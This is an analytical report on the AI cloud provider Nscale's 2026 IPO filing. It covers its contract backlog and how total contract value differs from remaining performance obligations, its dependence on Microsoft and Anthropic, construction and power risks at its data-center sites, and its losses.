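Nscale evidently left out Microsoft's option on 700 MW in Texas as well. At the early August average of about $61 million per megawatt across Nscale's contracts, the option would have been worth about $43 billion, more than the $38 billion Nscale reported for all its contracts at the end of 2025. Serverless customers pay for each token (a small unit of text) that a model processes, according to Sacra, so there is no fixed total to count for them either.

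### Revenue and remaining performance obligations

Nscale's revenue, which is what it earns by providing its service, was $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. In the November amendment to its S-1, the company estimated $307.5 million for the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). That leaves about $167 million for the third quarter, or about $670 million a year at the same rate. Earning $103.4 billion at that rate would take more than 150 years, so almost all of the total depends on machines Nscale has yet to switch on.

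Accountants have their own measure of signed business, remaining performance obligations (RPO), which is the part of the price in customer contracts that a company has not yet earned because it has not yet provided the service. The $677 billion of future services that Microsoft reported in October is an RPO figure.

TCV and RPO would be equal on the day a customer signs a simple, binding contract, but RPO then falls as the company delivers the service. In the example of $100 million a year for five years, RPO falls to $300 million after two years, while TCV stays at $500 million until the contract ends because it covers the whole term. The difference is still small for Nscale because it has earned so little of the total.

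Remaining performance obligations (RPO) generally exclude optional purchases and any period for which the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. They also exclude payments that count as rent under lease accounting rules, and companies disclose those payments separately. A contract to rent particular machines in a particular building may partly be a lease, so Nscale's RPO could be well below its total contract value (TCV) even if every customer were firmly committed. Accounting standards define RPO but not TCV, so two neoclouds may calculate TCV differently. Investors comparing Nscale with CoreWeave or Nebius would first need to check how each company defines TCV.

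The Next Web (2026) reported on 4 September that Nscale also told investors it could produce about $18.1 billion of revenue and $13.6 billion of adjusted earnings a year, and that it called both figures illustrative. Nscale's contracts had an average term of 5.7 years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Dividing $103.4 billion by 5.7 gives $18.1 billion, so the revenue figure seems to be the contract total spread evenly over the average term.

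To earn that much in a single year, Nscale would need all its contracted sites to be running at the same time. That could happen in 2028 at the earliest, when it expects the first phase in West Virginia to open. A long delay there could mean that some older contracts end before the newest ones start. The $13.6 billion is a poor guide to profit because adjusted earnings usually exclude interest and depreciation, which are among the largest costs of a company that borrows money to buy chips.

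Active TCV is a better guide to near-term revenue. It had risen to $6.4 billion by the November amendment, according to Dina. Over 5.7 years, that would bring in about $1.1 billion a year.

### How the total grew

| Date | Active TCV | Active and contracted TCV | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.3% |
| Early August 2026 | no figure reported | about $51 billion | – |
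| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6.0% |

The total rose by about $13 billion between December and early August, probably largely because Microsoft kept signing agreements until April, including one for the expansion at Narvik. The total then doubled within four weeks.

Most of that jump came from Anthropic's August agreements, worth up to $44.6 billion. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* said at the time that it was not publicly known whether the $51 billion already included this deal. The S-1's figures show that it did not. Microsoft's agreements, all signed by April, were worth $43.8 billion, so adding Anthropic's would have brought the early August total to at least $88 billion.

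Excluding Anthropic's contract, the increase was about $7.8 billion, which The Energy Mag attributes to contracts with other AI developers. The capacity figures support this explanation. Nscale's capacity rose by 539 MW in August, from 831 MW early in the month to 1,370 MW at the end. Data Centre Review reported that Anthropic's agreement covers around 460 MW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. That leaves about 80 MW for the other new customers. These figures imply that both Anthropic and the others agreed to pay a little under $100 million per megawatt. The match may be partly luck, because several of the numbers are rounded, but it leaves little of the increase unexplained.

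The new contracts had a considerably higher TCV per megawatt than the old ones, which averaged $61 million. Newer chips are probably part of the reason, since customers pay for computing and a Vera Rubin system does more of it per megawatt. Anthropic's six-year term may also be longer than that of many earlier contracts. The higher TCV per megawatt doesn't necessarily mean more profit per megawatt, because Nscale also has to pay more for the chips.

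The total rose by only $2.4 billion between August and 12 November. Active TCV rose by $3.8 billion, so the part still to be delivered fell slightly, from $100.8 billion to $99.4 billion. For investors worried about unbuilt sites, this was better news than another large contract, although 94% of the total still depended on future deliveries.

### Dependence on two customers

Microsoft and Anthropic together account for up to $88.4 billion, or about 85% of the total at the end of August. The table shows how each customer's share changed during that month.

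| Customer | Early August 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $43.8 billion (86%) | $43.8 billion (42%) |
| Anthropic | none | up to $44.6 billion (43%) |
| All others | about $7 billion (14%) | about $15 billion (15%) |

The August contracts halved Nscale's dependence on Microsoft, but Nscale still relied on a few customers, and Anthropic's share was now larger than Microsoft's. Other neoclouds have a similar problem. 李 cites a Bloomberg estimate from March that Microsoft and Meta together provided about half of the annual revenue of Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam.

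The Anthropic figure is "up to" $44.6 billion. Nscale reaches 85% only by counting the full amount, so the headline total includes the most that Anthropic could pay under the agreements. If Nscale delivers only half the capacity, Anthropic will presumably owe about half the money.

Nscale also depends heavily on completing the West Virginia campus, which was not yet in service. Anthropic's agreements for that campus account for about 43% of TCV. The Texas contract with Microsoft is probably worth about $12 billion at the prices reported in 2025, or 12% of TCV. A long delay in West Virginia would affect several times as much business as a similar delay in Texas, and more than ten times as much as the delay at Loughton.

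Current revenue comes from other sites. Nscale attributed much of its growth in the first half of 2026 to GPUs in Portugal and Norway that started running in that period. The chips in Portugal serve Microsoft, so Microsoft is very likely the unnamed customer that provided 52% of revenue. Anthropic accounts for 43% of TCV, but its contract will bring in nothing until Nscale delivers the first machines in West Virginia. For the next year or more, Nscale's income will probably depend on Microsoft much more than the contract total suggests.

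Resvoll (2026) reported in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* that Anthropic described extensive commitments to Nscale in the prospectus for its own share sale. The prospectus is stronger evidence of these commitments than a joint press release, because investors can sue a company if its prospectus is misleading. But whether Anthropic eventually pays the full $44.6 billion depends mostly on what Nscale delivers.

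The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called Nscale "a puny, relatively new entrant in the neocloud race", despite its rapid growth and large backlog. That description fits Nscale's revenue, but a small neocloud could become a large one within a few years if it finishes its sites. Nscale's dependence on a few unfinished sites and two customers is therefore a stronger objection than its current size.

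### From signature to payment

Regular income from a contract can begin long after signing, as with Nscale's Anthropic agreements. Nscale added their full value to contracted TCV when the companies signed in August, but it planned to deliver the capacity in batches, so that Anthropic could use some machines while Nscale was still installing others.

Under one of the agreements, the service term for each tranche starts only after Anthropic accepts that tranche, according to EconoTimes. Nscale can then move the tranche's value from contracted to active total contract value (TCV) and start earning revenue from it. How often Anthropic pays, and how soon after being billed, has not been reported.

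Nscale has not published the size of the tranches, so this example of a delay assumes that one tranche is a tenth of the agreement, or 46 MW. It would bring in $4.46 billion over six years, or about $740 million a year. If Anthropic accepts it in March 2028, the payments run until March 2034. If a missing transformer delays acceptance by a year, they run from March 2029 to March 2035.

Anthropic would still pay $4.46 billion in total, and Nscale's total contract value would not change. But Nscale would receive $740 million less in the first year, when it might already owe interest on the chips. At an interest rate of 10%, delaying the six annual payments of $740 million by a year would also reduce their value at the start of the term by about $300 million, from about $3.2 billion.

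The loss would be greater under a contract with a fixed end date, because a late start would shorten the time the customer uses and pays for the machines. Microsoft's agreements run to 2033 at the latest, but the published terms do not specify whether a late start would extend them. If they end on fixed dates, a year's delay on a five-year contract would cost Nscale a fifth of the contract's revenue.

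After acceptance, Nscale's take-or-pay terms require the customer to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, at a price fixed for several years. If Anthropic left a third of its machines idle because people used Claude less than expected, it would still owe Nscale the full amount. Nscale told investors that these contracts give customers predictable prices and the company long-lasting cash flows.

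Take-or-pay protects Nscale against weak customer demand, but not against its own failures. Anthropic's payments depend on Nscale delivering the capacity and keeping it available. If a cooling failure stopped a third of the machines, Anthropic would probably owe less for that period. Take-or-pay did not help Nscale at Loughton, because Nscale never delivered any capacity there for Microsoft to pay for.

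The fixed price also creates risks for both sides. If market rents for GPUs fall, the customer must keep paying the higher price. If Nscale's electricity or repair costs rise, it earns less profit unless the contract lets it pass on the increase. Falling rents therefore give a customer with a fixed price a strong reason to examine its exit rights, and the supplier a strong reason to meet every deadline.

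### Missed deadlines and the right to leave

Anthropic's agreements with Nscale include milestones that Nscale has to reach and strict standards for keeping the computing capacity available. According to 李, Anthropic may end the agreements if Nscale fails to meet these requirements. The exact milestones, and how long Nscale would have to correct a failure, have not been made public.

Nscale reported in September that it had no binding commitments for the financing it needed to fulfill the Anthropic contracts. Without the money, Nscale cannot order enough chips or pay its builders, and it would miss the delivery milestones. Anthropic could then leave, even if it has no separate right to do so over financing. Lenders are more willing to provide money when a customer is firmly committed, so Nscale has to persuade them that it can deliver before Anthropic's exit rights take effect.

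Whether Anthropic would use such a right depends partly on the market. If rents for comparable machines had fallen by 30% before delivery, Anthropic could save up to $13 billion by leaving and renting elsewhere, or it could threaten to leave and ask Nscale for a lower price. If computing capacity were still scarce, it would have good reason to give Nscale more time. Anthropic has agreements with other suppliers, including one worth $50 billion with Fluidstack and one worth $45 billion with SpaceX, but their capacity may already be in use or reserved for other work.

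Prepayments could make delays and exits easier for Nscale to handle. A customer that pays part of the price before delivery helps fund construction and has more to lose if the project fails. If Anthropic paid 10% in advance, for example, Nscale would receive about $4.5 billion, or about 15% of the $30 billion or more that Dina reports the campus still needs. The payment would usually reduce later bills, so it would not increase TCV, and Nscale might have to return it if Anthropic ended the contract.

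Delay penalties would have the opposite effect. Contracts for large projects often require the supplier to pay a fixed sum for each day or week of delay, up to a limit. Customers may also receive credits when a service is unavailable for too long. A penalty of 1% of annual payments for each week of delay would cost Nscale about $7 million a week for the 46 MW tranche in the earlier example. Press reports on the S-1 mention neither prepayments nor delay penalties in Nscale's contracts, so their size, if they exist, is unknown.

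The terms of the Microsoft agreements are even less clear. Microsoft's exit from Loughton shows that a signed agreement with Nscale can end before delivery, and the other Microsoft contracts may contain the same exit clauses. Contracts at sites with electricity are much safer if Microsoft could leave Loughton only because of the long power delay than if it could leave any site by paying a fee.

李 also treats OpenAI's withdrawal from projects with Nscale in Norway and Britain as evidence that customers can leave long-term contracts. These are weaker examples than Loughton, because OpenAI had not signed a firm contract in either country and its withdrawals may not have reduced TCV.

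Microsoft then took over the Norwegian capacity, and according to a September report, Google was planning to take OpenAI's place in the British project. In West Virginia, Anthropic replaced Microsoft. When a site has a realistic prospect of power, Nscale seems able to find another customer fairly quickly. In those cases, losing a customer does much less damage than the lost contract value suggests, although the new customer may pay a different price. Loughton will be harder to fill because a new tenant would face the same wait for electricity.

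### Loughton's share of the total

Nscale probably included Loughton in the $103.4 billion. It announced the project with Microsoft in September 2025, and the S-1 total covers Microsoft agreements signed from that month onward. The long wait for power would not have removed the contract from TCV, which includes signed contracts even when the site is delayed. The Telegraph reported in mid-October that Microsoft had recently ended the agreement, which suggests it was still in force on 31 August.

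The evidence is not conclusive on whether the $103.4 billion included Loughton. Reports on the S-1 give a total for Microsoft but no value for each site, and Microsoft may have given notice earlier than the press reports suggest. The increase to $105.8 billion in November does not show that Loughton was never included. If Nscale had counted the contract, it should have removed it by then, but new contracts could have more than replaced it.

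Neither company has published the value of the Loughton contract. The table therefore gives estimates for the original plan of 50 MW and 23,040 GPUs, based on the prices of Nscale's other contracts.

| Basis of the estimate | Average value | Estimated value of Loughton | Share of $103.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts on 31 August 2026, per megawatt | $75 million | $3.8 billion | 3.6% |
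| All contracts in early August 2026, per GPU | $176,000 | $4.1 billion | 3.9% |
| Microsoft contracts reported in 2025, per GPU | $120,000 | $2.8 billion | 2.7% |

The estimate per megawatt may be somewhat too high, because the expensive Anthropic agreements raise the average. Excluding them, Nscale had about $58.8 billion of contracts for 910 MW, or $65 million per megawatt. At that price, Loughton would have been worth $3.2 billion.

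The second estimate divides about $51 billion by the nearly 289,000 GPUs that were running or under contract in early August. Of these, 194,000 were Vera Rubin chips, which probably cost more to rent than the GB300s originally planned for Loughton. But by March 2026, Nscale was planning to use Vera Rubin chips there instead. If Microsoft had agreed to pay as much per megawatt as Anthropic did, the 50 MW would have been worth about $4.8 billion, or 4.7% of the total.

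The lowest estimate is closest to the original agreement because it uses the values that European Business Magazine reported for Microsoft contracts with the same type of chip. But $120,000 per GPU may be too low for what Nscale now counts. Nscale's TCV was $38 billion at the end of 2025. If customers other than Microsoft accounted for no more than the $7 billion they had in early August, Microsoft's share was at least $31 billion. Divided among the 191,600 GPUs at the four original sites, that is about $160,000 each, which would put Loughton at $3.7 billion. This assumes that Microsoft signed no other agreements with Nscale before the end of the year.

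A reasonable estimate is therefore $3 billion to $5 billion, most likely a little under $4 billion. That is about 3% to 5% of Nscale's total and perhaps 7% to 11% of Microsoft's part. If Nscale removed a contract of this size after August, it must have signed between $5 billion and $7.5 billion of new business by 12 November to raise the total by $2.4 billion.

The $3.8 billion lost at Loughton equals about 3.7% of the $103.4 billion, but it is more than all the business Nscale had in service at the end of August. Spread over the average term of 5.7 years, it would have brought in about $660 million a year, almost exactly the whole company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

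## The other sites Nscale must power and build

### How much capacity is running

When Nscale published its S-1 in September 2026, it had five data centers in operation, totaling 55 MW, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian report on the company's filings. That was 4% of the 1.37 GW Nscale counted as active and contracted. It had sold the rest but not yet delivered it. About 25,000 of its 461,000 active and contracted GPUs were running. That is about 2.2 kW of capacity per running GPU, the same as Nscale had planned for Loughton, so the chip and power figures are consistent.

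In August SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg, put Nscale's data center capacity at 831 MW and its goal at about 11 GW. Most of the 831 MW had yet to be delivered.

By the November amendment to the S-1, Nscale had seven active sites and about 50,000 GPUs running. The amendment does not include the sites' combined power, but at 2.2 kW per GPU it would be around 110 MW, or 8% of the 1.37 GW. Nscale took about two years to get its first 25,000 GPUs running, then added as many again in two and a half months. Even at that faster pace, about 10,000 a month, the remaining 411,000 would take until spring 2030. The pace could still rise, because a large site can add tens of thousands of GPUs at once.

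Four sites account for about 85% of the 1.37 GW. They are the Monarch campus in West Virginia (about 460 MW under contract), Ward County in Texas (240 MW), Narvik in Norway (230 MW) and Sines in Portugal (probably about 230 MW).

### The 10 GW pipeline

The 10 GW of potential power capacity in the S-1 is what Nscale's sites might have if it completes every planned expansion and obtains the electricity. Nscale has not published a breakdown, but the largest figures it gives for individual sites add up to about 9.9 GW: Monarch could have 8 GW, Ward County 1.2 GW, Narvik 520 MW, Loughton 90 MW and Glomfjord, another Norwegian site, 60 MW. Monarch, which has yet to open, accounts for four fifths of that total.

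Nscale still has to obtain grid connections or build power stations to turn this potential capacity into powered sites. The grid connection at Loughton may take until the 2030s.

Nscale's plans for Hemnes, in northern Norway, are at an even earlier stage. Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, reported in June that the company wanted to build a data center of up to 1 GW there, but that other projects would first have to drop out of a full queue for power. Adding 1 GW for Hemnes to the S-1 total of 9.9 GW gives 10.9 GW, close to the 11 GW that Bloomberg reported in August. Nscale may have left Hemnes out of the S-1 total because it did not yet control the site, but the difference could also be due to rounding.

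Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* argues that getting GPUs is no longer the main bottleneck for companies like Nscale. They need power, cooling, land, permits, chips, financing and customers on matching schedules, and a site that lacks any of these earns nothing. Nscale's 10 GW pipeline still has some value, because a company that already controls land and a route to power can expand sooner than one starting from nothing. But Nscale has customers for only about a seventh of that capacity.

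### Glomfjord, Norway

Nscale's site in Glomfjord, Norway, just north of the Arctic Circle, had only 6.4 of 30 MW running in October and was six months behind schedule. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) named the site and identified the customer as ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Dina called it Nscale's flagship site in Norway, which could also describe Narvik, a much larger project more than 200 km away.

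Glomfjord has had electricity for years. Hydrokraft opened a data center there in 2021 and Arkon bought it in 2022, according to Data Center Map's *Nscale Glomfjord AI Data Centre*. It stands in an industrial park and uses local hydropower. Datacenter Forum reported that the site operated at 30 MW and was expanding to 60 MW, with a standardized design from the builder InfraPartners, so the delayed 30 MW is probably the expansion.

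Nscale's site list, *Data Centers*, also says that Glomfjord already delivers 30 MW of operational computing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the S-1. If Glomfjord had 30 MW running in the old part and 6.4 MW in the new, and Sines was using at least 20 MW, the two sites would have totaled at least 56.4 MW, more than the 55 MW that Nscale reported for all five. The 30 MW figure for the old part probably describes its electricity supply rather than AI machines in use.

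In an October report based on DCD's coverage, ServerNews attributed the six-month delay to slow construction, restrictions from local authorities, a transformer fire and leaks in the cooling system. The fire, in December 2025, destroyed electrical distribution equipment, but temporary generators kept the cooling running and the project lost little time. Nscale fixed the leaks within weeks, without interrupting the customer's service. If this is right, most of the delay came from the slow construction and the local restrictions, which ServerNews does not explain. The information came from unnamed people familiar with the project, who may have had reasons to play down the problems.

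Nscale's customer contracts include penalties for late delivery, according to EconoTimes. ServerNews' source said Nscale had avoided penalties at Glomfjord by warning the customer in advance.

Nscale has also had to house its builders, and it moored a floating hotel, the Kalmar, near the site to speed up the work. Wilkins (2026), in *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge*, reported that the vessel was a detention barge. Remote places in northern Norway have cheap hydropower but few spare construction workers or beds, and Nscale may be short of both at Hemnes.

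Nscale was half a year late with the Glomfjord expansion, even though it had power, a customer and a standardized design there. The expansion is about one forty-fifth the size of Monarch's planned first phase.

### Narvik, Norway

Nscale and Aker announced Narvik in July 2025 as a jointly owned site with 230 MW at first and another 290 MW later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) described it as the first European site in OpenAI's Stargate program. Microsoft has since replaced OpenAI as the customer, and Nscale has taken over the project from its partnership with Aker. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that Nscale has also formed a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the facilities.

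The first phase is smaller than 230 MW. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes a loan for a 108 MW data center. That is about 2.1 kW for each of the 52,000 GB300s in Microsoft's original order, so the loan probably covers the site for those chips. In May Nscale (2026) announced that it could borrow the same amount again for another 115 MW, but the banks had not yet committed the money.

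Satellite images give some independent evidence of progress. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* reports that groundwork began by July 2023 and construction of the first building began in August 2025. On 5 July 2026, the first building's cooling equipment looked complete, workers were still installing cooling at the second and third, and none of the three appeared to be operating. Epoch AI expected the first two to be fully operational by the end of 2026, with 92 MW for computing equipment. That is consistent with a 108 MW site, since cooling also needs power.

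According to a photo caption in Valle's June article, the first Narvik data center should be ready in 2027. Both dates could be right if Nscale starts some machines in December and finishes the rest in the new year. Narvik may also have been one of the two sites that became active between August and November, but ServerNews does not name them.

Narvik will run on local hydropower at 4 to 5 cents per unit, about half the price in some other parts of Europe, according to Epoch AI. The power has to travel through the regional network and the national network, which is run by state-owned Statnett. Reports on the first phase mention no shortage on either network. The planned 290 MW expansion is less certain, since northern Norway has its own queue for power.

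Nscale has had trouble with the Norwegian authorities at Narvik too. On 29 September, Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) reported that NVE, the energy regulator, had warned Nscale of a coercive fine. NVE said the company had started building without submitting a required analysis of how others might use the data center's waste heat. Authorities use such fines to make a company comply, so Nscale will probably submit the analysis late and may have to pay. The warning should not stop the project, but skipping the analysis was an avoidable mistake at a site so important to Nscale.

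### Sines, Portugal

Sines is the only one of Nscale's four large sites known to be serving Microsoft already. Start Campus, a Portuguese data center developer, owns the campus and provides the building, power and seawater cooling, while Nscale installs the chips, an arrangement called colocation. Nscale had the first 12,600 GB300s in service by about spring 2026, roughly on time.

Computer Weekly expected these chips to draw around 20 MW at first, less than the 33 MW that Epoch AI lists for the site. Twenty megawatts would be 1.6 kW per GPU, which is fairly low for a GB300 under full load.

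The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Nscale had committed to supplying Microsoft with more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs at Sines from late 2027. Across all its active and contracted capacity, Nscale averages about 3 kW per GPU. At that rate, the new chips would need about 200 MW, six times the power available to the first group.

At Sines, Start Campus must have the buildings and electricity ready, and Nscale must get the chips, which Nvidia has no duty to deliver to it first. Nscale says the site is designed for gigawatt-scale deployments, so the land and overall plan should not be the problem. The main risk is therefore equipment. Construction delays would also be harmful, and Nscale would have less control over them than at its own sites.

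### Ward County, Texas

Nscale leases its Texas site, near Barstow in Ward County, from Ionic Digital, a Bitcoin-mining company. A Bitcoin mine already has a large grid connection, which probably explains how Nscale could promise 240 MW within a year. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the site would open in the third quarter of 2026.

In March 2026, however, Computer Weekly gave the start as the third quarter of 2027 and the capacity as 234 MW. The later date could be a mistake or reflect a one-year delay. Nscale announced the lease and the original date, but apparently never published the later one.

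Nscale's GPU totals rule out a full opening of the Texas site in 2026. On 31 August Nscale had about 25,000 GPUs running, including 12,600 in Portugal, so Texas had at most about 12,000. In November the worldwide total was 50,000, so Texas had at most 37,000 of its planned 104,000. Nscale had always planned to deliver in phases, so it may have met the original date with a first group of machines. Wheatley wrote in October that the site was believed to be on track.

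The equipment has also changed. On 31 August, the date of the S-1's count, Nscale (2026) announced a loan to buy GB300 and Vera Rubin systems for Ward County, supporting about 275 MW of IT load, which is the power for the computers alone. With 15% to 20% more for cooling and losses, the whole site would need about 320 to 330 MW, well above the 240 MW in the original announcement.

Nscale may already have arranged the extra power. If it hasn't, part of the site and most of the later expansion to 1.2 GW will depend on a larger connection to the Texas grid. Equipment seems to be the greater risk for the first 240 MW, because Nscale arranged the loan for chips, networks and cooling only a month before the end of the quarter in which it was supposed to start service.

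### Monarch, West Virginia

Monarch is the largest and least finished of the four. Nscale agreed in March 2026 to buy its developer, American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp). CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject* also named Fidelis New Energy as a party to the deal. The campus covers up to 2,250 acres (about 9 square kilometers) in Mason County.

Nscale promised 2 GW of power by the first half of 2028 in its announcement of the purchase, distributed by AAP. Its website lists the first phase as 1.35 GW of computing capacity by early 2028. These figures are compatible, because the computers would need perhaps 1.6 GW with cooling, and a site that makes its own electricity needs spare generators.

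Nscale plans to power Monarch from a state-certified microgrid instead of waiting for a utility to connect the campus. In May, The Next Web named Caterpillar, which makes gas and diesel generators, among Nscale's partners for the first phase, so the power will probably come from gas generators. If Nscale installs them in stages, it can start the first computers before the last generators arrive.

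By generating power on site, Nscale also takes on work that a network company and a power station owner would normally do. If gas supplied all 2 GW at 40% efficiency, the generators would burn about 400 million cubic feet (11 million cubic meters) a day at full output, so the site would need a large pipeline connection. It would also need air-pollution permits, transformers and a control system that keeps the supply stable when thousands of GPUs start or stop together.

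Anthropic's contract is for 460 MW, which would need about 550 MW with cooling, or a little over a quarter of the planned 2 GW. Nscale could therefore deliver everything Anthropic has signed for even if it finished the first phase late.

The buildings may be harder. Epoch AI's dates for Narvik imply about 17 months from the start of the first building to full operation. At that pace, Nscale would have needed to start its first Monarch building around September 2026 to open in early 2028. Narvik's first two buildings together will have only a fifth of the capacity Anthropic has ordered.

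Microsoft, not Anthropic, was Nscale's first choice of tenant for Monarch. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 GW of Vera Rubin systems, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. That would have filled the first phase. The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that Microsoft withdrew in the summer while reviewing its data centers, and that Google declined the capacity after examining its spending. Neither reason concerns the site's power, but two of the world's largest buyers of computing capacity still turned Monarch down.

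Anthropic's August agreement was a firm contract that replaced about a third of the capacity in Microsoft's letter. On 29 September, Anthropic used its right to seek capacity in a second building, which gave the companies 60 days, until 28 November, to negotiate in good faith. If they signed, Anthropic would have 15 working days to use the same right for a third building. Using the right shows that Anthropic wants more capacity at Monarch, but does not oblige it to sign.

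### The delivery risks compared

Two smaller sites are due in 2026. Nscale is installing more than 4,600 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the family that includes the GB300, in Keflavik, Iceland, on a campus run by the data center company Verne. It also plans up to 40 MW at a colocation site in Madison, North Carolina, that needs refitting. Nscale says the utility Duke Energy has secured 99 MW for Madison, more than twice what the site initially needs.

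| Site | Customer | Capacity and chips | Land and building | Power and who must deliver it | Due date and latest status | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway | ByteDance | 30 MW expansion, 60 MW in all | Nscale, in an industrial park | hydropower, existing supply | six months late, 6.4 MW running in October 2026 | construction |
| Narvik, Norway | Microsoft | 230 MW, first 108 MW for about 52,000 GB300s | Nscale, on land from Aker | hydropower through the regional and national grids | first phase due around the end of 2026, no building running in July | construction |
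| Sines, Portugal | Microsoft | 12,600 GB300s, then more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs | Start Campus | renewable power from Start Campus | first chips running, next group from late 2027 | equipment |
| Ward County, Texas | Microsoft | 240 MW, first planned for 104,000 GB300s | leased from Ionic Digital | Texas grid, probably through the landlord's connection | start given as third quarter of 2026 or 2027, no full opening by November 2026 | equipment |
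| Monarch, West Virginia | Anthropic | about 460 MW of Vera Rubin systems, 1.35 GW in first phase | Nscale | on-site microgrid built for Nscale, probably running on gas | 2 GW of power by first half of 2028, talks on second building | on-site generation |
| Madison, North Carolina | no public name | up to 40 MW | colocation partner | Duke Energy | due in 2026, equipment loan closed in August | construction |
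| Keflavik, Iceland | no public name | about 15 MW, more than 4,600 GPUs | Verne | geothermal and hydropower through Verne | due in 2026 | equipment |
| Hemnes, Norway | no public name | up to 1 GW | no public details | regional and national grids | no date, power queue full | grid |

Permits are a secondary risk at several sites but are not the main risk at any site. The local restrictions at Glomfjord and the missing analysis at Narvik have delayed Nscale or may cost it money, but both projects are going ahead. ServerNews reports that Nscale warns investors in its S-1 about construction accidents, refused permits and delays caused by public authorities or utilities.

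Like Loughton, Hemnes cannot open until a crowded public grid has room for it. The same constraint applies to any capacity above the original 240 MW at Ward County and to Narvik's later expansion. Glomfjord, the first phase of Narvik and the part of Sines already running do not appear to have this problem. Monarch avoids the public grid, but Nscale has to build a power system there many times larger than any it has operated.

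### Whether Loughton is an exception

Nscale's argument that the "London-wide grid issue" does not affect its other contracts is fairly strong. Apart from Loughton, its largest contracted sites are in Norway, Portugal and the United States, which a shortage of transmission capacity around London does not affect. If the 1.37 GW included Loughton's first 50 MW, those 50 MW were less than 4% of the total. No other site with an announced customer is known to have had its power delayed by several years.

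Critics have concerns beyond the grid. In the headline of its September article, The Information argued that Nscale's unbuilt data centers undercut its pitch for a $35 billion valuation. In March, after the Monarch purchase, it had called Nscale the "riskiest AI firm", ahead of CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank. Rijo concluded from the S-1 that Nscale still had to finance and build much of its capacity.

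The March judgment is partly out of date. Nscale has since put tens of thousands more chips into service and replaced Microsoft's letter of intent for Monarch with a binding contract from Anthropic. But its record on deadlines supports the critics. Sines opened roughly on time, in a building that another company had finished in 2024. Glomfjord, where Nscale had to add the capacity itself, was six months late even though electricity was already available. Loughton had been falling behind schedule before the grid problem became public, and the start date in Texas is unclear.

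A delay like Glomfjord's would be manageable at most of these sites, since a customer waiting six months for 30 MW can often use other machines. A delay at Monarch would be harder to manage because the site has about a third of Nscale's contracted megawatts, and its buildings, generators and chips all have to be ready at about the same time. Nscale has not yet completed a project of its own at a tenth of Monarch's size.

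## Nscale's finances and the postponed stock-market listing

Nscale had a net loss of $1,020.1 million on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2025, it lost $368.9 million on revenue of $10.4 million, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the S-1 filing.

### What made up the loss

Nscale spent more on running its services than customers paid for them. Rijo puts the cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing the services) at $189.6 million before depreciation, or $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, up from 75 cents a year earlier. Part of the increase probably came from opening new sites, because Nscale has to pay for space, power and staff before a customer accepts the machines. If so, the ratio should improve as the sites fill up.

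Product and technology cost another $51.3 million. Together the two items exceeded revenue by about $100 million. The other $920 million, or 90% of the loss, must have come from depreciation, administration, interest and other charges.

Depreciation spreads the price of a machine over the years it is useful. At Epoch AI's estimate of $103,000 per GPU for the Portuguese site, 25,000 GPUs would have cost about $2.6 billion. Depreciation over five years would be $260 million per half-year, and many of the chips had not been running for the full half-year. Interest was probably small too, because Nscale had only $137.4 million of debt at the end of June. Depreciation and interest therefore leave more than $600 million unexplained.

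Much of this loss was probably an accounting charge that used no cash. A company that has issued warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price, often has to record a loss if they become more valuable. 杨 reports that Nscale gave Nvidia warrants in its 2025 funding round, and Nscale's valuation rose to $14.6 billion in March 2026. The loss in the first half of 2025 also looks too large to have been mostly cash, since Nscale's last announced share sale at that point had raised only $155 million. If this explanation is right, the reported loss considerably overstates how fast Nscale was using up its money.

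Nscale estimated a net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months, Dina reported, which implies a loss of about $670 million for July to September, up from an average of $510 million in the first two quarters. Revenue grew faster, from about $37 million in the first quarter and just over $100 million in the second to about $167 million in the third, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell to about $4.

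### How a neocloud finances a site

A neocloud usually pays for a site's land, design work and equipment deposits with equity, the money it raises by selling its own shares. At that stage the site has no income to repay a lender. Shareholders accept the risk that the site will never open in return for the chance that their shares will rise a great deal if it does.

Loans normally pay for most of the chips. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* reports that funds managed by Pimco, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the $1.4 billion loan Nscale signed in February. Nscale said the loan covers only part of its GPU purchases.

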